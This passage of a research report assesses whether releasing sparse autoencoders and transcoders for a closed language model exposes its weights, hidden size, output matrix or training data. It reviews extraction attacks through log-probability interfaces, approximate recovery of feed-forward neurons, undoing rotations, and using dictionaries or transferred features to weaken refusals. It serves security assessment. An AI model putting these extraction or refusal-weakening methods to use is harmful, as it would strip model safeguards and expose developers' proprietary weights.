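The bias is therefore the average activation minus the average contribution of the features. An outsider with only the tensors does not know mean(f), so they cannot tell how far the bias is from the average activation. If the publisher also reports how often and how strongly each feature fires, the outsider can calculate mean(f) and recover the average activation. This is only a list of 2,048 numbers per layer, which describes typical activity but not how the model computes anything.

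### The geometry of decoder directions

The angle between two decoder directions shows how similarly a dictionary represents two features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million public features from six open models. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, features that respond to a single word had an average cosine similarity of 0.103 to one another, compared with 0.022 among the other features.

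They also compared the main decoder directions of neighbouring layers, on a scale where 1 means both layers use the same part of activation space. The score between the first two layers was 0.26 in GPT-2 small and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B. Later pairs scored above 0.9 in GPT-2 small and mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 in Gemma. This comparison needs only the decoders, so an outsider could repeat it on a closed model to find where the model reorganises its representation. That might interest a competitor, but it falls far short of revealing the weights.

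Much of this geometry is specific to the dictionary rather than the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of the same feed-forward block in Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. Fewer than 5% of the features in one had a close match in the other. An outsider with a single dictionary cannot tell which directions would recur. Comparing it with a second dictionary for the same layer would help, so a publisher that releases several versions reveals more about the model than the dictionaries would separately. McDougall and colleagues released repeat versions of some of their Gemma dictionaries, but this did no harm because the models' weights are public.

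### What a transcoder adds

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder gives anyone who supplies an activation an estimate of what the feed-forward block would add to the residual stream, because it imitates that step in the model's computation.

The estimate can be fairly good. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a public transcoder accounted for about 85% of the variation in the block's output at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The publisher had not stated the transcoder's activation function, so the researchers tried more than one. With the wrong function, the transcoder accounted for only about 1% of the variation. They could run this test because they had the model, but an outsider studying a closed model would have to guess the function.

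Transcoders also contain imperfect copies of the model's neurons. In most recent open models, the feed-forward block computes:

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Each neuron has a row in W_gate and a row in W_up, which together determine how strongly it responds. It also has a column in W_down, which is the vector it adds to the output. In what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, the encoder row resembles the sum or difference of a neuron's W_gate and W_up rows, and the decoder direction resembles that neuron's W_down column.

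They measured how many of the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a W_down column that matched at least one decoder direction:

| Minimum cosine similarity | Transcoder with 32,000 features | Transcoder with 256,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 78% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

Widening the transcoder to a million features brought no further gain.

A vector that matches at these thresholds only approximates the true column of weights. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, it differs from the column by 44% of the column's length even after the best possible rescaling, and at 0.7 it differs by 71%. A block rebuilt from such vectors could contain large errors.

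Shabalin and Piotrowski also had the real weights to compare with. An outsider would have to work out without them which features copied neurons, and only about 7% to 11% of the features in Google's transcoders for the later half of Gemma 3 4B did. A second transcoder would narrow the search to features that appear in both. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 256,000 features each from different starting values, 62% of the recurring features copied neurons. This share depends on the training method, and was at most a fifth for JumpReLU transcoders of the same width.

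For transcoders of equal width, the share of neuron features grew with model size, from about 4% in the later layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 18% in the 27-billion-parameter one, mainly because larger models have more neurons to copy. All 13 transcoders in the comparison came from dense models, which have one feed-forward block per layer, so the trend may not hold for the mixture-of-experts designs common among larger models.

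A publisher's training choices could make the exposure much worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest initializing each row of a transcoder's encoder to a neuron's input direction plus a little noise, because training then converges faster. In their test on Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. For a closed model, publishing a transcoder trained this way would come close to publishing the neurons' input weights in disguised form.

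SAEs only partly avoid the problem. An SAE for the output of a feed-forward block is trained on sums of W_down columns. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's SAEs of this kind, about 4% of features matched a neuron at the looser threshold of 0.5. They did not test SAEs trained on the residual stream, the kind Qwen published.

Some transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix that maps the input straight to the output alongside the features:

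ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

With a hidden size of 2,048, W_skip holds about 4.2 million numbers. For given feature strengths, training pushes it towards the best linear prediction of what the features leave unexplained. An outsider therefore gets an explicit summary of the block's roughly linear behaviour. W_skip is not one of the model's own matrices, and nobody can recover W_gate, W_up and W_down from it without further information. McDougall and colleagues and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) both found that skip connections improve the imitation.

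### Why imitating a block does not recover its weights

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Doubling a neuron's row in W_up and halving its column in W_down leaves the block's output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. So even someone who imitated the block perfectly could not determine its original weights from its function alone. This would not matter much to a thief, who could use any equivalent set.

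Inaccuracy is a bigger obstacle. A transcoder learns to match the block's output on typical inputs, but it can still respond wrongly to small changes in them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real block, which record how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 in the Gemma 3 4B layer. The neuron features alone reached the same score, and all the other features together only about 0.05. Lieberum and colleagues also found that inserting transcoders into a model harmed its predictions more than inserting SAEs on the block's output, with the same number of active features.

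The size of a release does not protect the withheld weights. The feed-forward block in that Gemma layer has about 79 million weights, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has 1.3 billion parameters, more than enough to hold them. The argument that the weights are safe therefore depends on how poorly training copies them.

Attention remains almost entirely hidden. The usual SAEs and transcoders process each token's vector separately, and none of their tensors contains information about which earlier tokens the model draws on. Researchers who trace a computation through transcoders take the attention patterns from the running model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) estimated how features affect attention by multiplying decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, but an outsider does not have these matrices, which determine how much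 the model attends to each token.

Some suites, including McDougall and colleagues', also contain SAEs for the output of the attention heads. These would show what kind of information attention passes on, and their shape would reveal the heads' combined width, but they would not show how the model chose which tokens to attend to. A full stack of transcoders without attention would process each token separately, so it could not write coherent text.

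An outsider could try to copy the closed model by reusing the transcoders and training new attention blocks on the model's answers. This would plausibly be cheaper than training a copy from scratch, but no one seems to have tested it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery of parameters impractical for billion-parameter models, but warns that partial recovery can help attackers or competitors.

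### Tables of affected output words

The lists of affected output words on feature pages come from the product of the model's output matrix, W_U, and the decoder:

T = W_U W_dec

The table T has one row per vocabulary token and one column per feature. With an illustrative vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would hold 19.7 billion numbers. Every column of T is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of W_U, so the rank of T is at most 2,048, the hidden size. Two matrices with a total of about 576 million numbers determine the whole table.

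This has three consequences, all proved:

- An outsider could find the hidden size from a block of the table with a few thousand rows and columns, provided the entries were precise enough and the matrices had full rank.
- From the complete table alone, they could recover W_U up to an unknown transformation of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* left the same ambiguity, and measured its accuracy after aligning its result with the true weights.
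- If they also had the decoder, W_U would be the only unknown in the equation and they could solve for it. Publishing both would amount to publishing the output matrix.

Liu and Deng normalise each decoder direction before the multiplication, as the model does with its final activations. This rescales the entries but does not raise the limit on the rank.

Lists of the top ten words reveal far less. They include only one in every 15,000 entries of each column, or 1.3 million entries for a whole layer, which is far too few to determine 576 million unknowns.

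The risk to the withheld weights increases somewhat if the publisher prints scores next to the words and also releases the decoder. Each score then gives one equation for the 2,048 numbers in that token's row of W_U. An average token would appear in about nine lists per layer. If all 48 layers had pages, and each page also listed the ten most suppressed words, an average token would have about 840 equations. That is too few to recover its row, but tokens that appear unusually often might have more than 2,048. Rounding and near-duplicate features would make the calculation harder, and whether it would work in practice is untested. A publisher can remove most of the risk by printing the words without their scores.

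The words listed for a feature show which tokens the model groups together. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng's list included "freezer", "frozen" and "chilled". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed Liu and Deng's tests for a coherent list. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. Most such groupings are what a speaker of the language would expect, so an outsider learns little about the weights from them.

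### Token embeddings in the early layers

A token's embedding is the vector that starts its residual stream. The first layers add little to it, so the decoder directions of their features might approximate the embeddings, and measurements partly confirm this. Cho and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.67 between the decoder directions of single-word features and the embeddings of their words, compared with 0.39 for other features. The similarity fell in deeper layers. At a similarity of 0.67, even a decoder direction scaled to fit the embedding as closely as possible has an error of about 74% of the embedding's length.

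Features this specific are also rare. Cho and colleagues found 364 in GPT-2 small, almost all in the first layer, and about two dozen across all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries they studied had between 16,000 and 25,000 features per layer. In wider dictionaries, a larger share of features are specific to single words, so a dictionary as wide as Qwen's could expose more.

The exposure would be uneven across the vocabulary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each have their own feature, while less common ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. For a less common token, an outsider would get at best a blend of several embeddings.

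Encoders show a similar pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that many encoder rows in the earliest layers lined up with a coherent group of input tokens, but very few did after the first third of the model. They tested whether the groups were coherent but did not measure how closely the rows matched any embedding.

### Hiding the coordinates by rotation

A publisher could disguise a dictionary by rotating it, which means multiplying its vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q. Such a matrix turns or reflects the whole space without changing any length or angle. In two dimensions, the following matrix turns every vector by about 53 degrees:

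Q = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6]

Take two features, A and B, and one activation. To keep the arithmetic short, let A's encoder row equal its decoder direction and leave out the biases.

| | True coordinates | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Direction of B | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Activation | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A's score on the activation | 1 | 1 |

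The coordinates have all changed, but A's score and the angle between the features have not. The same holds in any number of dimensions. The publisher replaces W_enc with W_enc Qᵀ, W_dec with Q W_dec and b_dec with Q b_dec, and leaves b_enc unchanged. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b for any two vectors. An outsider can therefore still learn everything they could have learned from the original shapes and angles.

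A thief who somehow reconstructed all the weights in rotated coordinates would still have a working copy, because a model behaves the same if its coordinates and weights rotate together. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves this for models that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, and *QuaRot* (2024) explains that it works because RMSNorm's scaling depends only on a vector's length. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that the attention scores stay the same too. Rotation protects only against uses that need the true coordinates, such as sending a decoder direction to the developer's own steering interface.

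The proof assumes a single rotation, which *ARO* (2026) notes must be shared by the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. If a publisher rotated each layer's dictionary differently, a copy would need an extra conversion matrix between layers, and the outsider would have to find it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies another exception. Some models, including Gemma 3, normalise a block's output and rescale each coordinate separately before adding it to the stream, and rotating the weights of such a model changes what it computes.

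Anyone who knows enough vectors in both coordinate systems can undo a rotation. In the example, knowing that (1, 0) became (0.6, 0.8) is enough to find the angle. With a hidden size of 2,048, about 2,048 independent pairs would be enough if they were exact. For an open-weight model, anyone could compute these pairs. For a closed model whose interface returns true activations, an outsider could run the example texts from the feature pages and compare the results with activations rebuilt from the published feature strengths. The rebuilt activations are approximate, so this would take more pairs. It could plausibly work but is untested. An outsider with only text access has no true vectors to compare unless some of the weights leak.

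Reviewers lose little if the developer's interface rotates the activations it returns by the same Q, because every feature then fires exactly as before. If the interface returns unrotated activations, A's score in the example becomes 2.2 instead of 1, and reviewers cannot use the dictionary until they obtain Q. A separate rotation for each layer would also prevent reviewers from following a direction from one layer to the next.

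### Precedents for an attack

No published attack appears to start from a dictionary, but this is weak reassurance because few people may have tried. The closest precedent is TaylorMLP, which lets people run a model without seeing its feed-forward weights. It replaces the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point. *Taylor Unswift* (2024), which introduced the method, stated that nobody could reconstruct the weights from the coefficients. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) later reconstructed them in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*.

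The comparison is limited because the TaylorMLP coefficients are computed directly from the weights, while a dictionary is trained on activations and loses information in the process. Still, the TaylorMLP case is a reason to distrust claims that a release is safe merely because nobody knows how to reverse it.

Yang and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which an outsider with two candidate sets of weights should be unable to tell which one a release came from. An ordinary dictionary would probably fail this standard, because the outsider could run both candidates and see whose activations the dictionary reconstructs better.

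If a company built a closed model by further training an open one, a dictionary for the closed model might also reconstruct the open model's activations well, and so reveal which open model the company started from. McDougall and colleagues initialized their chat-model dictionaries from their base-model ones because, in earlier work, most features carried over between the two versions of a model. An outsider who identified the open model could then download its weights, which would be close to the secret ones, without extracting anything.

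## What has been extracted from closed models, and how far results carry between models

Without any dictionary, outsiders have recovered the hidden size of several commercial models and the output matrix of two of them, but no deeper weights. A dictionary would reveal the hidden size directly and describe inner layers that outsiders have not extracted. Dictionaries usually keep working after fine-tuning, so one dictionary can apply to several models. Features carry over less reliably between separately trained models, and the published methods for transferring them need access to both models' internals.

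### Recovering the output layer

A model's scores for the tokens in its vocabulary can vary in only as many independent ways as the model has hidden dimensions, for the same reason that the rank of a table of affected output words is limited. Someone who sees enough precise scores can therefore work out the number of hidden dimensions, as well as the output matrix up to an unknown transformation.

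In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the hidden sizes of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
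| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last three matrix costs are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those weights. For ada and babbage, the typical error per weight after alignment with the true matrix was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights in the researchers' tests on open models. An outsider would not have the transformation used for this alignment, which for babbage has about 4.2 million entries. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the exact matrix of an ordinary transformer from its scores alone.

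Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the number of independent directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They put the cost at under $1,000. Since developers often choose powers of two, they guessed that the true size was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

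Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as useful to customers. The set of scores a model can produce changes when its output matrix changes, so a customer could detect an unannounced update. If the scores change but the set does not, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. They also argue that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues likewise saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output matrix, although they thought it might help with later attacks.

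### Attempts to go further

Two years of follow-up work has improved recovery of the output layer but has not reached the layers before it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that most models normalise their final activation, which forces the scores onto the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. Someone who found this ellipse would know the output matrix up to a rotation, which leaves much less ambiguity than an arbitrary transformation would.

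The method succeeded on a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. For larger models, the cost of collecting scores grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the estimated cost was $1,056 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16.5 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, with a rough extrapolation for the 70-billion-parameter model coming to thousands of years on 64 processors.

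Nobody has extended the method to the layer below. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, because the earlier layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the obstacle is what can be learned about a model from the scores, rather than a technique that researchers have overlooked.

Outsiders can also estimate a model's overall size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model must store such facts in its parameters, and calibrated the results on open models of known size. The method requires only text access, and Li applied it to the major closed models. The estimates are coarse, with a 90% interval from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

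### How providers changed their interfaces

The 2024 attacks relied on two common options. One returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. The other, called logit bias, let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Developers had legitimate uses for both, such as measuring a model's confidence or blocking unwanted words.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to them, to prevent it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias was an effective defence but that restricting log-probabilities alone was not enough, since users could still slowly infer the scores from which token ranked highest.

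Later accounts disagree about how much providers still expose:

- In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's interface as still offering logit bias and the log-probability of the likeliest token. Its subject was a different leak, the recovery of hidden prompts from output scores.
- A few months later, Finlayson and colleagues called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and then only for a handful of models and through workarounds.
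- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. xAI returned eight per token, and Microsoft's Azure returned five.
- *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) states that providers have removed the specific queries behind the 2024 attack from major models.

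The options OpenAI currently supports vary by model, and its *Create chat completion* page warns that newer reasoning models may not support all of them. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quoted an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported getting log-probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. An outsider may therefore still find models that return some log-probabilities, but probably not with the combination of options that made the 2024 attack cheap.

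Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested how much an outsider could learn through a more restricted interface, one that returns only the log-probability of each token the model produces and doesn't allow logit bias. They estimated the hidden size from these log-probabilities, and then the number of layers and parameters from how long the model took to respond to inputs of different lengths.

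Timing-based estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average across 32 open models. Four were exact and twelve were within 10%. For models with more than three billion parameters, the average error in depth and parameter count was about 53%. The method was not tested on a closed commercial service, where varying hardware and traffic would make the timings harder to interpret.

The method is also expensive, typically using about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million. Ellis and colleagues needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack to estimate the hidden size to within 30%. The interface changes therefore made extraction considerably more expensive but did not completely stop the leak.

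### What a dictionary would add

The table compares these results with what an outsider could learn from a complete dictionary for the same closed model. The last column uses the mathematics from the previous section.

| Fact about the model | Obtained without a dictionary | Added by a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | Exact for five OpenAI models in 2024; 23% average error under tighter restrictions | The exact number, at no cost |
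| Number of layers | About 53% average error on larger open models | The exact number, if there is a file for every layer |
| Total parameters | Within a factor of about three | Little, since models of very different sizes share a hidden size |
| Output matrix | Recovered from two models, up to an unknown transformation | Possibly the missing transformation, if feature pages print scores |
| Feed-forward blocks | Nothing | An approximation, if the release includes transcoders |
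| Attention weights | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Hidden prompts | Recovered by text queries, including from live services | Nothing |

The disclosures in the first two rows are certain but of limited value. A dictionary would save an outsider the expense of an uncertain estimate, which has become more expensive as providers have tightened their interfaces. It would also undo one defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, padding the final layer so that a model appears wider than it is. In their example, GPT-2 small appears to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768, but a dictionary trained on the real residual stream would still have 768 rows in its decoder. OpenAI asked for two hidden sizes to be kept private, which suggests that some developers care about this information, even if competitors could do little with it.

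A dictionary and an extraction attack might reveal more about the output matrix together than separately. Suppose an outsider has recovered the matrix of a model with a hidden size of 2,048, up to the unknown transformation. If feature pages give a numerical score beside each affected word, and the publisher has also released the decoder, every score constrains the 4.2 million unknown numbers in that transformation. Ten scores for each of 131,072 features come to 1.3 million per layer, so four layers would provide more constraints than unknowns. Nobody appears to have tried this, and rounding and near-duplicate features would again make it harder.

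Publishing transcoders would add the most to what outsiders can already extract, since no one has extracted any part of a feed-forward block from a live service. Even then, a competitor would probably find it easier to copy what a closed model can do than to reconstruct its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's answers, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's account of its competitors' conduct, but the copying method it describes requires only text.

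### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually leaves much of its internal representation in place, so a dictionary trained on the base model often works on later versions. Kissane and colleagues reported this in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues found further evidence by comparing SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B with several trained on the instruction-tuned model. Replacing the tuned model's activations with the base SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from the SAEs trained on the tuned model.

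The base SAEs left more of the variation in the activations unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next word.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports results for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Inserting reconstructions from an SAE trained on the base model raised the loss (prediction error) by 0.863 on the base model and by 0.886 on the chat model, a difference of less than 3%. However, the test used ordinary web text, where a chat model and its base should differ least.

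Refusal carries over less completely. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this by training existing Gemma dictionaries further on real conversations. The original and retrained dictionaries had similar effects on the model's predictions, but the retrained ones reproduced the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the originals. At 0.86, the reconstruction misses the direction by about 51% of its length even after the best rescaling, compared with 20% at 0.98. A dictionary with a small average loss can therefore still have a larger error on refusal, the behaviour that matters most for misuse. Someone using a base dictionary to study refusals, whether to remove them or to check them, gets a less accurate representation of them.

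Developers rely on this kind of transfer. McDougall and colleagues report that starting from the base dictionaries makes training the chat dictionaries faster and more stable. The demonstration program that Qwen published with *Qwen-Scope* applies a dictionary trained on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base to the post-trained model.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model of GPT-4o, a closed model. They then used it to read the activations of post-trained versions during chats. If OpenAI published such a dictionary, it would probably still reveal information about later versions built on the same base, so the company would have to consider future products as well as the current one.

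A dictionary published for an open model can help outsiders study products that the publisher doesn't know about, because many companies fine-tune open models and offer the results as services without naming the original. Outsiders can sometimes identify the original anyway. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, describes a tool called LLMmap that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight interactions, even when the application added its own instructions. An outsider who had identified the original could download it with its dictionary and study a model closely related to the one in the product. They still couldn't steer the product through a text interface, and further training may have changed its refusals.

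### Between separately trained models

A feature's direction must be converted to another model's coordinates before it can be used in that separately trained model. Researchers have tried several ways of fitting this conversion, and have usually tested it by steering. Their results suggest that models arrange some concepts similarly, but that the conversion works much better for some behaviours than for others.

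An early attempt, *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), matched the word embeddings of different models and transferred a steering adjustment learned on GPT-2 Large to models ranging from 124 million to 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) matched output matrices instead, so steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models could reduce toxic text from the 8-billion-parameter one, despite their different hidden sizes. The method depends on the output matrices having similar geometry. The tests covered the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and models within each family are more alike than models from two different companies would be.

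*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a mapping between two models' internal activations to transfer vectors from one model to the other, and tested whether a transferred vector could make the receiving model answer in a chosen language. On average it could, but results varied widely between languages and were better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

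The same researchers sorted features by whether they stayed active when the wording of a prompt changed. Features that responded to the structure of the text transferred fairly consistently, but those that responded to meaning included both the best and the worst at transferring. An attacker interested in harmful subjects would mainly need features for meaning, and so could not count on any particular one transferring.

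*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether steering vectors transfer between models. The researchers derived a vector for each of many words from two models' Jacobians and fitted a rotation between the models on some of the words. They then used the rotation to transfer vectors for other words, which shared no stem with the first set, and steered the receiving model with them. They compared each transferred vector with the receiving model's own vector for the word, a random direction, and a vector transferred by a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched words. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

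None of these results shows how often a dictionary for one company's model can be used to remove refusals from another company's model. Whole dictionaries may also be harder to match than single concepts, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found little overlap even between two SAEs trained on the same block.

### Using an open model's dictionary against a closed one

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an open model's dictionary helps an attacker against a closed model. It would probably help little with steering, because the transfer methods all need embeddings, output matrices or activations from both models, and an outsider with only text access has none of these for the closed model.

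The 2024 extraction attack could have supplied the closed model's output matrix, which is one of the things needed to convert a vector from an open model, but only up to an unknown transformation. The converted vector would be in the wrong coordinates, and an attacker would still need an interface that accepts changes to activations. With such an interface, the attacker could also use the random-direction method that Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated, which needs no dictionary. A dictionary for the closed model would need no conversion, so publishing one adds more risk than publishing a dictionary for an unrelated open model.

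An attacker might gain more by transferring prompts. They could use an open model's dictionary to find prompts that weaken its refusal features, then try those prompts on a closed model. The two models would not need to share internal coordinates. To measure the dictionary's contribution, an experiment would have to compare these prompts with ones developed on the same open model without the dictionary.

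The risk is greater when the closed model is a fine-tuned version of the open one, because the coordinates would be nearly the same and the existing dictionary would probably still fit. If the company also let customers supply their own steering vectors, customers could use the published decoder directions without converting them.

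## Tests of whether dictionaries expose private or training data

No published experiment appears to have tried to recover text from a dictionary's weights, or to tell from the weights whether a particular text was in the training data. The closest experiments tested things that leak more than a dictionary does, mainly a model's activations on particular inputs. Researchers have recovered short prompts almost perfectly from such activations. A release is most likely to expose someone's text through feature pages, which display real passages that anyone can read.

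### Whose text could leak, and how

Publishing a dictionary could expose the text used to train the model, the text used to train the dictionary, or the prompts people send to the deployed model.

The text used to train a dictionary can overlap with the text used to train the model. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries for the base Gemma 3 models on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining text, so some documents may have been used for both. For the chat models, they took prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the answers. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between real people and other chatbots. Goodfire also used it to train its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained only on internet chats, according to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues,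 2024). The Qwen team used in-house data, so outsiders do not know which texts its dictionaries were trained on.

Private or training text could reach an outsider through four channels: the example texts on feature pages, the labels, any traces of training text in the dictionary's weights, and the activations or feature codes for particular inputs. A feature code is the encoder's output for one activation. Publishing a dictionary does not require releasing codes, but researchers and hosted tools routinely produce them.

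The seriousness of a leak depends on what the attacker learns. Discovering that a model's training data included medical notes is much less harmful than recovering one patient's note. Membership inference, in which the attacker already has a text and tests whether it was in the training data, falls in between. The result can itself be sensitive if, for example, the data came from a clinic.

### Example texts and labels

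A feature page can concentrate personal data that is rare in the corpus. A feature for email addresses, for example, will have a page full of them. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) found features that activated strongly on email addresses in the Enron corpus, a collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. McGrath and colleagues describe a cluster of features for names, although these represent general patterns, such as name prefixes and placeholders, rather than individual people.

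A publisher can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by taking the examples from a public corpus. Frikha and colleagues collected 20,976 short passages containing email addresses from 1% of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Anyone can already download a public corpus, but a feature page could make a person's details much easier to find. Frikha and colleagues located the addresses with a simple pattern search, and a publisher could screen its example texts in the same way. This would catch email addresses more reliably than a medical history told in ordinary words.

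An example text proves only that the passage was in the corpus the publisher used for its pages. To show that the model was trained on the passage, an outsider would need to know that this corpus was the same as the training corpus, or find other evidence.

Feature labels reveal the subjects discussed in a dictionary's training data, but not individual records. McGrath and colleagues report that many of the harmful features in their dictionaries concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content and reflected parts of the LMSYS chats. Goodfire kept these labels out of its public service, but someone who saw them could infer that some users had discussed crimes in graphic detail, though not who they were or what they wrote. This reveals nothing new because the LMSYS chats are public. But if a company trained a dictionary on its own customers' chats, similar labels would disclose what those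 customers talk about as a group.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closest to testing a published dictionary. It used versions of Gemma 3 1B that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. The researchers ran prompts through each model, passed the layer 22 activations to an SAE, and fetched the labels of the active features from Neuronpedia. Another language model judged which labels related to the quirk. The main score was the share of active features with a relevant label, measured on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

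This experiment tests how well published labels can describe a secret inside a model, not whether the dictionary leaks one. The labels presumably belong to a dictionary for the ordinary Gemma model, in which case any information about the quirk must come from the altered model's activations. The judge also knew what the quirk was, so it could recognise a relevant label more easily than an outsider.

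### Recovering the subject of fine-tuning

Activations can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when it is processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer:

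δ = mean activation (fine-tuned) − mean activation (original)

To interpret δ, they then translated it into the words it most resembled. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it and read the output. For the cake model, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model inserted baking instructions into unrelated answers.

To measure how much this revealed, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent could only chat with the models. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

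| Result | Agent with activation differences, 5 further queries | Best chat-only agent, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the broad purpose | 91% | 39% |
| Scored at least 4 out of 5, which generally required specific details | 30% | 1% |

The details were facts that appeared throughout a set of training documents, and the steered text resembled those documents in format and general content. Even the high scores therefore do not mean that a record was recovered. A client's name that appeared in a single document would leave a much weaker trace.

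The traces were also stronger when the training was narrower. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average scores no longer rose above 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

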